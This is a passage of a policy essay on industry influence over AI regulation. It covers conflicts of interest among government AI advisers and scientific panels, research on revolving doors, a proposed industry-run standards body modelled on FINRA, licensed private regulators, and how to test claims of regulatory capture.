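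Two months later, Bordelon reported a more direct link in *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs the oldest of these programmes, had placed a group of AI fellows in the Senate with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The association said the companies had no part in choosing or managing the fellows. That is a real protection, and pooling money from five rivals helps a little, since no single company can claim the fellows as its own. But the association still has a reason to keep its donors happy if it wants to run the scheme again.

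### White House advisers and their waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings after his appointment, including at least $85 million of his own. He also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

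The White House gave David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, ethics waivers for crypto and later for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the first, from March 2025, which covers "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In ethics law, that phrase means matters that affect a whole group of companies, such as a rule, rather than a contract with one of them. So the waiver let him work on industry-wide policy, where his holdings could gain most.

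Ethics officials may grant a waiver if a financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work, and they compare the holding with the person's total wealth. A $2 million stake is 1% of a $200 million fortune but two thirds of a $3 million one, so a wealthy investor can keep shares that an engineer would have to sell. This makes some sense, because each company matters less to the richer person's finances. But the comparison works badly for someone with hundreds of small stakes that would all rise in value under lighter rules.

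Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. His spokeswoman answered that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money, which is plausible given what he sold. The facts fit both views, since a person can lose money on the stakes he sells and still favour the ones he keeps. Settling the question would require comparing his advice with what a disinterested adviser would have recommended, which nobody can do while the advice stays private.

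Congressional Democrats questioned the waivers and Sacks's temporary status. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) in May, they asked the Office of Government Ethics, whose director the president had fired three months earlier, to explain the crypto waiver. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025) in September, lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked, because the lighter rules for temporary staff assume that the job is temporary. He resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile from a campaign group that tracks such appointments. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the White House on AI policy, announced in June that he would leave at the end of that month (Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan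 to leave position* (2026)).

### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. His task is to advise the Commission's president and its vice-president for technology, and to write a report with recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes an unpaid post that lasts until 31 March 2027 and covers the "entire industrial AI ecosystem", from data centres and chips to large language models. It also mentions that he will contribute to policy on how innovation fits with EU law.

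The Commission said it had checked for conflicts before the appointment and found none. Snabe would suspend his seats on the board of C3.ai, a software company, and on Google Cloud's advisory group. Eunews reported that he could stay at Siemens but would attend fewer board meetings there.

Four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission to revoke the AI Envoy's appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites the Staff Regulations, which forbid officials and special advisers to deal with matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. The letter lists the envoy's shares in C3.ai, worth over $4 million, a board seat and shares at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and a board seat at Temasek, a fund that invests in Amazon and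 Nvidia. Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year lobbying the EU, and had lobbied for the AI Act not to cover AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. The appointment came weeks after Siemens helped secure a rollback of the Act, according to Haeck's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026).

Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also questioned the choice of Snabe (Bertuzzi 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). Commission spokespeople answered that the role was neither legislative nor regulatory and that he brought expertise the Commission lacked (Padovanews, *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*). They also said "robust safeguards" were in place, some of which would apply after he left (Agence Europe 2026, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards"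 in place*).

The defence has some merit. Few people know as much about how factories use AI as the chairman of Siemens, and when a report openly comes from him, readers can take his interests into account. But suspending his board seats doesn't address his shares, which gain or lose value whether or not he attends meetings. He also can't easily step aside from matters that affect Siemens, because the company makes industrial software and factory equipment and so has an interest in almost everything in his remit. The post costs the EU little because it is unpaid, but that also means all his income comes from elsewhere.

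In August the Commission told members of Parliament that it could not release its conflict-of-interest assessment for privacy reasons (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). Outsiders therefore know the conclusion but cannot check the reasoning. A version without personal details would have shown which holdings the officials considered and why they thought partial attendance at Siemens was enough.

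On 10 September the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to answer the campaigners' letter, which the Commission had ignored for three months (MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026)). This inquiry was narrower than some coverage implied, because it mainly concerned the failure to reply rather than the ethics of the appointment. The groups had called for the appointment to end, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that it "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. The Ombudsman had not ruled on that claim. A case dated 12 November, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), does concern whether the appointment complied with the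 Staff Regulations and the rules on special advisers.

### Scientific panels

Members of scientific panels usually keep their ordinary jobs, grants and consulting work. The EU's panel under the AI Act advises the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation. Its members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. They must declare anything that others might reasonably see as compromising their independence, including relevant facts about close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change (Official Journal of the European Union (2025)).

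The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted stricter limits. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that the Commission could not "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. It also warned that companies would go to court over any decision that relied on a panel with conflicts of interest. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had annulled a decision to refuse approval for a medicine, because an expert who advised on it had ties to a rival product. Weak conflict-of-interest rules can therefore help companies overturn strict decisions as well as obtain lenient ones.

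A United Nations panel of 40 scientists reports each year on the opportunities and risks of AI, but it can't make rules. Nafeez Ahmed's Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing. At least one such tie is public. LawZero, the non-profit that the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio helps lead, has received money from Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

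The United Nations' *FAQ* requires members to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. None of this contradicts the charge, because a rule that requires members to declare conflicts assumes that some will have them. But acknowledging that members have such interests does not mean admitting that anyone slanted the report. A donor who funds research on AI dangers may hold shares in an AI company and still want to hear bad news about it.

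The main gap is that outsiders can't see the declarations. Two months before the Byline Times article, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or any member's interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the UN's AI panel started without a settled procedure because governments could not agree on one and adopted a vague resolution.

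Tucker and colleagues also noted that the report relied on developers' benchmark scores for its own claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers do much of the safety testing themselves. Declarations of interest cannot fix this problem, because a panel of scientists who owned no shares would face it too.

### Whether the next job changes decisions

Most of these disputes end with a suspicion that nobody can test, because each adviser gives advice once. Researchers have had more success testing such suspicions in fields where officials make many similar decisions and their later jobs are on record.

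Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied US patent examiners, who often leave to join the law firms that file applications with them. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also more generous to other firms they might have joined, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents received fewer citations from later ones, which suggests that they were worse, and that the pattern didn't arise simply because examiners join firms that file good applications.

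In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that represent defendants in such cases had been tougher on average, judged by how much of investors' losses the agency recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. This is probably because law firms want to hire lawyers who win. However, there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

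Visibility may explain why the two results differ. A trial is public, so a prosecutor can impress future employers by winning it. Few people outside the firm involved notice a patent examiner's decision, so the examiner can please the firm more easily by being generous to it. If that is right, government testers have a career reason to look for serious flaws in a company's model only when they can publish them. The White House's 2026 pause on CAISI's public reports would then have weakened an incentive that served the public. This is a guess based on two other professions, and nobody has collected equivalent data on AI testers.

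Evidence on lobbyists suggests that companies pay for access as well as expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by about 24% when that senator left office, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

The best data on expert panels come from drug regulation. Committees of outside experts vote on questions about new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the usual odds of voting in its favour, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had almost five times the usual odds,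 which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like those with no ties.

That last result probably doesn't carry over to AI rules, even though many AI consultants work for several developers. A vote on one company's drug can hurt its competitors, so ties to both sides may cancel out. A rule on testing binds all the large developers at once, so if an expert is paid by three of them, each tie is a reason to want the rule weaker. The finding applies better to an expert who judges a single company's model.

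The effect on outcomes may also be small. In an earlier study of 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) found only a weak link between conflicts of interest and votes. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the result of any meeting they examined. Votes are only part of a panel's work, though, and a persuasive member may influence colleagues who have no ties.

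### What the remedies stop, and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but by itself it doesn't prevent people with conflicts of interest from taking part. At least one member declared a conflict in 73% of the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, and about 1% of members recused themselves.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20. When the guessers were told about this incentive, the advisers' average suggestion rose to $24, apparently because they felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned. The guessers discounted the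 advice too little, and their guesses rose from about $17 to $18. Unlike the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model, people seem to correct for only part of a bias they know about.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The burden of disclosure* that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing seemed like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people decided in private. An official should therefore get an expert's declaration of interests from the ethics office before they meet, and decide after the expert has left.

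Recusal keeps an expert out of a decision, which removes both their bias and their knowledge from it. It suits experts with a narrow conflict of interest. For example, a tester who owns shares in one company can leave that company's model to colleagues, though a small team then has fewer people to test it. Recusal does little for someone who writes rules for the whole industry or, like Snabe, advises on all of it.

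Selling the shares also removes the financial conflict when experts work on general rules, but it does not change their friendships, outlook or career plans. It is expensive for the people governments most want to hire. If the researcher with $2 million of shares sells them and the price doubles within a year, she has given up a $2 million gain for a salary of perhaps $200,000. Extending the tax relief to temporary staff would remove one excuse for a waiver, but it would not make up for that gain.

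Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do in their next job. EU law also permanently bars former officials from working on cases they handled in office. After an inquiry into a competition official's move to the private sector, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission had given the official a list of cases to avoid and kept it updated. But when the Ombudsman reviewed 54 moves at 15 EU agencies, it found that only four of the agencies checked whether former staff obeyed the restrictions, The Brussels Times reported.

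A list of cases also works better for competition law than for AI rules, because a person who helped to write a general testing standard has affected every company. The obvious alternative is to forbid any job in the industry for a year or two, but AI changes every few months, so many engineers would never take a government job on those terms. If companies mostly pay for access, as the study of lobbyists suggests, a ban on contacting former government colleagues would stop most of the harm and still let engineers go back to building models. But it would not stop officials from being lenient in the hope of being hired, which is the problem the patent study found.

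An outright ban on experts with industry ties would prevent the most conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude the most expertise. Congress limited the FDA's use of panel members with conflicts of interest in 2007, then relaxed the limits in 2012 after the agency complained that it had trouble filling seats. Pham-Kanter's results point to a narrower rule that would exclude people with ties to only one affected company, especially members of its advisory board, and would have kept many of the others. The equivalent in AI would bar a developer's current advisers and shareholders from evaluating that developer's models, but let them explain to the evaluators how such tests work.

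## Standards bodies set up by AI companies

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to experts who enter government, but not to experts who stay at an AI company and write safety rules there. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members. The original proposal included a federal supervisor, but the version the companies were preparing by September did not.

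### From an essay to a plan

The plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July. In it, he asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

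The body Hassabis proposed would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above a threshold as "frontier". Developers would submit these models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis also imagined the body coordinating a slowdown among the leading companies.

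According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the heads of the other two companies had asked for something different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum like the one for nuclear energy.

Hassabis's version suited Washington better. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that even David Sacks, who had generally opposed regulating technology companies, preferred it to direct government control. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC, a US financial regulator, as supervisor. Two people who had seen a draft executive order told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced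 models (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, wrote that progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken to President Trump about the plan in the week of 17 August, but accounts differ on who made the call. Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg called Trump. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), which relays Business Insider, reports that Trump made the call and that Zuckerberg asked only that the body's appointees share the president's light-touch approach. The second account cites one unnamed White House official, but it is consistent with an earlier Semafor report that Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk persuaded the White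 House to put a previous order on AI oversight on hold.

After discussions among the three companies, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the further detail comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

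According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes the same report in more detail, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests, which could duplicate CAISI's. SAFA's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

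The group had discussed several possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. They included the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, President Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano of CAISI. 李 also lists Christiano as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. If that is right, he would be advising on standards for auditors who inspect a company his own board oversees.

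On 29 September Trump announced a separate voluntary accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Auditors need standards to audit against, and SAFA could supply them. The detailed reports about SAFA date from September, so it is unclear whether the companies will meet their launch date.

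### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Our purpose* describes it as a vehicle for "cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety and responsibility".

PYMNTS's *AI Companies Hope to Close Global Regulation Gap* reported that the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised $10 million for a safety fund. The money was for academic research on testing models for dangerous abilities. Mobile World Live reported that an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, would distribute it with advice from a committee that included company representatives. The Forum has since published technical reports on how its members test models and manage risk, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information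 about threats and vulnerabilities.

This is useful work, and the agreement to share information probably needed such a body, because a company won't readily tell a rival about a weakness in its own model. But the Forum doesn't punish members who ignore its reports. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another such organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by founding one. SAFA's founders looked to FINRA because they hope for stronger enforcement.

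### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business, so even the largest brokers have to take it seriously.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC publishes them for comment, must approve most of them before they take effect, and can change them later. When FINRA accuses a member of breaking a rule, a panel hears the case, usually one FINRA officer and two people from the industry. The member can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body cannot use that kind of government power alone.

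| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary review, later a condition of US release | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | No government role |
| Board | More public members than industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Not settled |
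| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not settled |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not described | Not described |

The draft executive order could have created some of what the second column lists, but not what the first lists. A president can't order private companies to join a private body and obey it, so compulsory membership would need an act of Congress.

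The SEC supervises self-regulatory organisations, and an energy regulator supervises a similar body that writes reliability standards for the power grid, so Kahn isn't quite right that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to do this. The grid's history shows the risk of starting with voluntary rules. Utilities founded the body in 1968 and followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and investigators found that grid operators had violated those standards. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, after the blackout and 37 years after the body was founded. Yoshua Bengio's main objection to Hassabis's plan was that it lacked a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules.

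### How well FINRA disciplines its members

Much of the criticism of FINRA comes from people who know it well. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label, though SLCG has an interest in finding fault because it works for firms that litigate over securities.

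Independent research on FINRA gives a mixed picture. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct again. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms rehired many of them. FINRA could have barred more of these people, but the study can't show how they would have behaved under a government regulator. The study was possible only because brokers' disciplinary records are public, largely through a database that FINRA runs. If SAFA collects incident reports and keeps them private, outside researchers won't be able to study it in the same way.

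The clearest failure was at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market could set prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid at least $250 for the gap, when competition might have cut it to $125.

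The dealers belonged to the NASD, which was supposed to prevent this. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had let its dealers have too much influence over how it enforced the rules. It required the NASD to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Two academics, not the NASD's own staff, had exposed the problem using price data that anyone could analyse, and the SEC had the power to force a change. SAFA, as its planners have described it, would have no agency above it with that power, and outsiders have no data comparable to stock prices for checking an AI company's safety tests.

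### What a private body can do better

The usual argument for leaving standards to companies is that they can write them faster. The European record supports this, since JTC 21 took more than five years to produce a standard with legal effect. Three companies with similar engineering could agree on a test in months, and Hassabis wants to revise the tests about four times a year. A private body could also pay the salaries that specialists expect and buy enough computing power to run large tests, which CAISI can't easily do on its budget.

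The United States already has a slower private process for writing standards. ANSI (2026) announced a project in which a committee it accredits would write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. To be accredited, the committee must be open to everyone with a material interest and prevent any one interest from dominating. SAFA's founders could submit their drafts to such a committee, although they would lose some speed.

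Another advantage is that companies can apply one standard everywhere without waiting for a treaty. If models had to pass the tests to be sold in the US, the standard would also apply to foreign developers who want American customers. Kahn points out that it would still not cover a model that a government built for its own use. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that allies would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

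A better argument for a private body is that a president might find it harder to control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. That includes the SEC, so FINRA's supervisor is less independent than it was. The pause in CAISI's public reports shows that presidential control is a practical concern.

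Gadinis doesn't want companies to write the standards themselves. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee that was, in his words, "a club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto who sits on the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The accountants had expertise from the start, but they became independent because the SEC withheld the recognition they wanted until they reformed.

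### Costs, rivals and the law

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. If a review cost a developer $5 million in staff time and computing, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million.

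Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier to spare small companies. But the standards body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and SAFA's founders have some of the best models. A low threshold would burden their smaller rivals, while a high one would exempt those rivals for now but leave them out while the founders settle the rules.

李 reports that SAFA's planners don't expect to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, although they could come under its standards later. Some people in the industry worry that the rules will then keep these developers out. For example, Hassabis proposes a duty to repair serious faults after release, but the maker of a downloadable model can't make anyone install the repaired version. Engineers who have never released a downloadable model could easily write a rule that only their own employers can follow, without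 meaning to harm anyone.

Meta and Nvidia have their own reasons to object to a standards body. Meta has released many of its models openly. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a coordinated slowdown would reduce its sales. 李 says that the heads of both companies publicly opposed a new regulator. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible", though he was criticizing the warnings rather than a standards body. Both companies signed the September accord, which promises outside audits, so they seem to object less to audits than to a permanent body with powers over them.

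Gomez's word "cartel" also raises a legal problem, because rivals who agree to slow down their products risk breaking competition law. Courts have shielded some agreements among brokers from that law because the SEC supervises them closely. A body with no supervisor would have a weaker claim to that protection, so SAFA may be least able to coordinate a slowdown, which might be its most important power in an emergency.

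Funding is another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid the agencies rating their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what "safe" means. They would also tie companies' funding to multiyear access to their models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

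If a voluntary body like SAFA only adds to what the law requires, the public loses little even when its standards are weak. It becomes dangerous if legislators accept its certificate in place of compliance with their own rules. If SAFA gave its members 15 days to report an incident and New York accepted that in place of its own 72-hour limit, three companies would in effect have changed the law's deadline. OpenAI has already asked California for a similar concession.

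### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to use private expertise without letting companies set the goal. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident. It would then license several private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would choose the methods and compete on cost and quality. The government would check their results and revoke the licence of any that fell short.

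Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked briefly in the White House in 2025, suggested a voluntary version. Companies that joined an approved private body and met its standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. This would give companies a reason to join, but it would take away a legal remedy from people those customers harm, so the standards would have to be good enough to make up for that loss.

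Clark has an obvious interest in how governments regulate Anthropic, but the scheme is stricter than SAFA in the most important respect, because a public authority sets the target and can close down a regulator that misses it. Its main weakness is that companies pick their regulator and may pick the most lenient. Competition improves a service when buyers want a good one, but a company buying regulation may prefer a regulator that is cheap and undemanding.

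Revoking licences would prevent this only if the government could tell which regulators were lax. Suppose companies have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year under a good regulator and a 1% chance under a lax one. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 99% under the good regulator and 90% (0.99^10) under the lax one, so the government would usually see no difference between them. It could compare regulators' results directly for frequent harms, such as fraud or leaks of personal data. For rare harms, it would have to inspect the regulators' tests, which requires the kind of staff that the companies and private regulators would also be trying to hire.

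## How to tell influence from capture

Companies that help write AI rules sometimes get what they asked for. Anthropic asked California for 15 days to report an incident, and SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. Google and Microsoft objected to the EU code's copyright checks on other people's datasets, and the final text has none. A campaigner and a company could disagree about whether either result was capture or a correction, and the result alone wouldn't settle it.

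### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could rebut, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly explains a good part of the shift.

The account of the public interest has to be specific enough to argue with, such as "Outsiders should be able to check a company's safety claims before release" rather than "AI should benefit society." People who work on AI policy disagree about the goals. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts to list 14 different aims for regulating general-purpose AI, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest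 from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That works well for a code or a technical standard, which exists to carry out a statute, but not for SB 53, which is itself the statute in dispute.

Showing that a policy shifted requires comparing it before and after. Showing what caused the shift is harder, and Carpenter and Moss complain that people often point to a motive instead of proving the cause. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which a son quarrelled with his father days before the father was killed. The police should question the son, but the quarrel alone can't convict him. Evidence that an industry benefited from the shift doesn't prove that it caused the shift either. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

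This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real capture. Their closest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct US agency that controlled entry to the airline business. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in the board's case, Carpenter and Moss think proof of the airlines' part remains elusive. The evidence for a charge of capture against an AI rule that is one or two years old will usually fall further short of the standard.

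Counts of meetings and seats don't show what would have served the public, whether any text changed, or why. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023, but that figure shows only who had access. People from companies and consultancies made up 55% of the JTC 21 members that campaigners could identify, yet the committee refused to adopt the international management standard that large companies were pushing.

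Even a link between meetings and rule changes proves little. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major US rules before agencies issue them. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, rules that outsiders discussed with the office were 29% more likely to change than others. But outsiders ask for meetings about contentious rules, which probably change more often anyway. Meeting counts are still worth collecting because they show where to look and who was absent.

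### What researchers have measured

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups which channels of industry influence mattered most in AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems officials consider and which measures they use. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

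The answers help explain how technical advice can tilt a discussion without containing anything false. One expert said that companies like to argue over engineering details, where officials and charities are weakest. Another described a congressional hearing at which former officials, now working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information with points that suited the company.

These numbers are counts of opinions, though. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably raised the counts for the channels on it. No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the US, the UK or the EU, so nobody could describe the effect on a finished rule. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy, and their main fear was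 weak regulation or none.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "capture mechanisms" and searched for them in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a recognised method, but the first round shows how much the coding depends on judgment. The results also depend on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters articles.

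A more serious problem is that the list includes hyping technology and disregarding existing laws alongside lobbying and bribery. A company that ignores copyright law may do a lot of damage, but it hasn't captured anyone, because the law is as strict as before. Birhane and colleagues also recorded arguments that companies use to justify capture, such as the claim that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, which is sometimes true. For example, Anthropic told California that nobody can write a full test plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, and the bill's sponsors agreed.

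Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any mechanism affected a rule. They also call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which may be right, but a count of news reports can't establish that.

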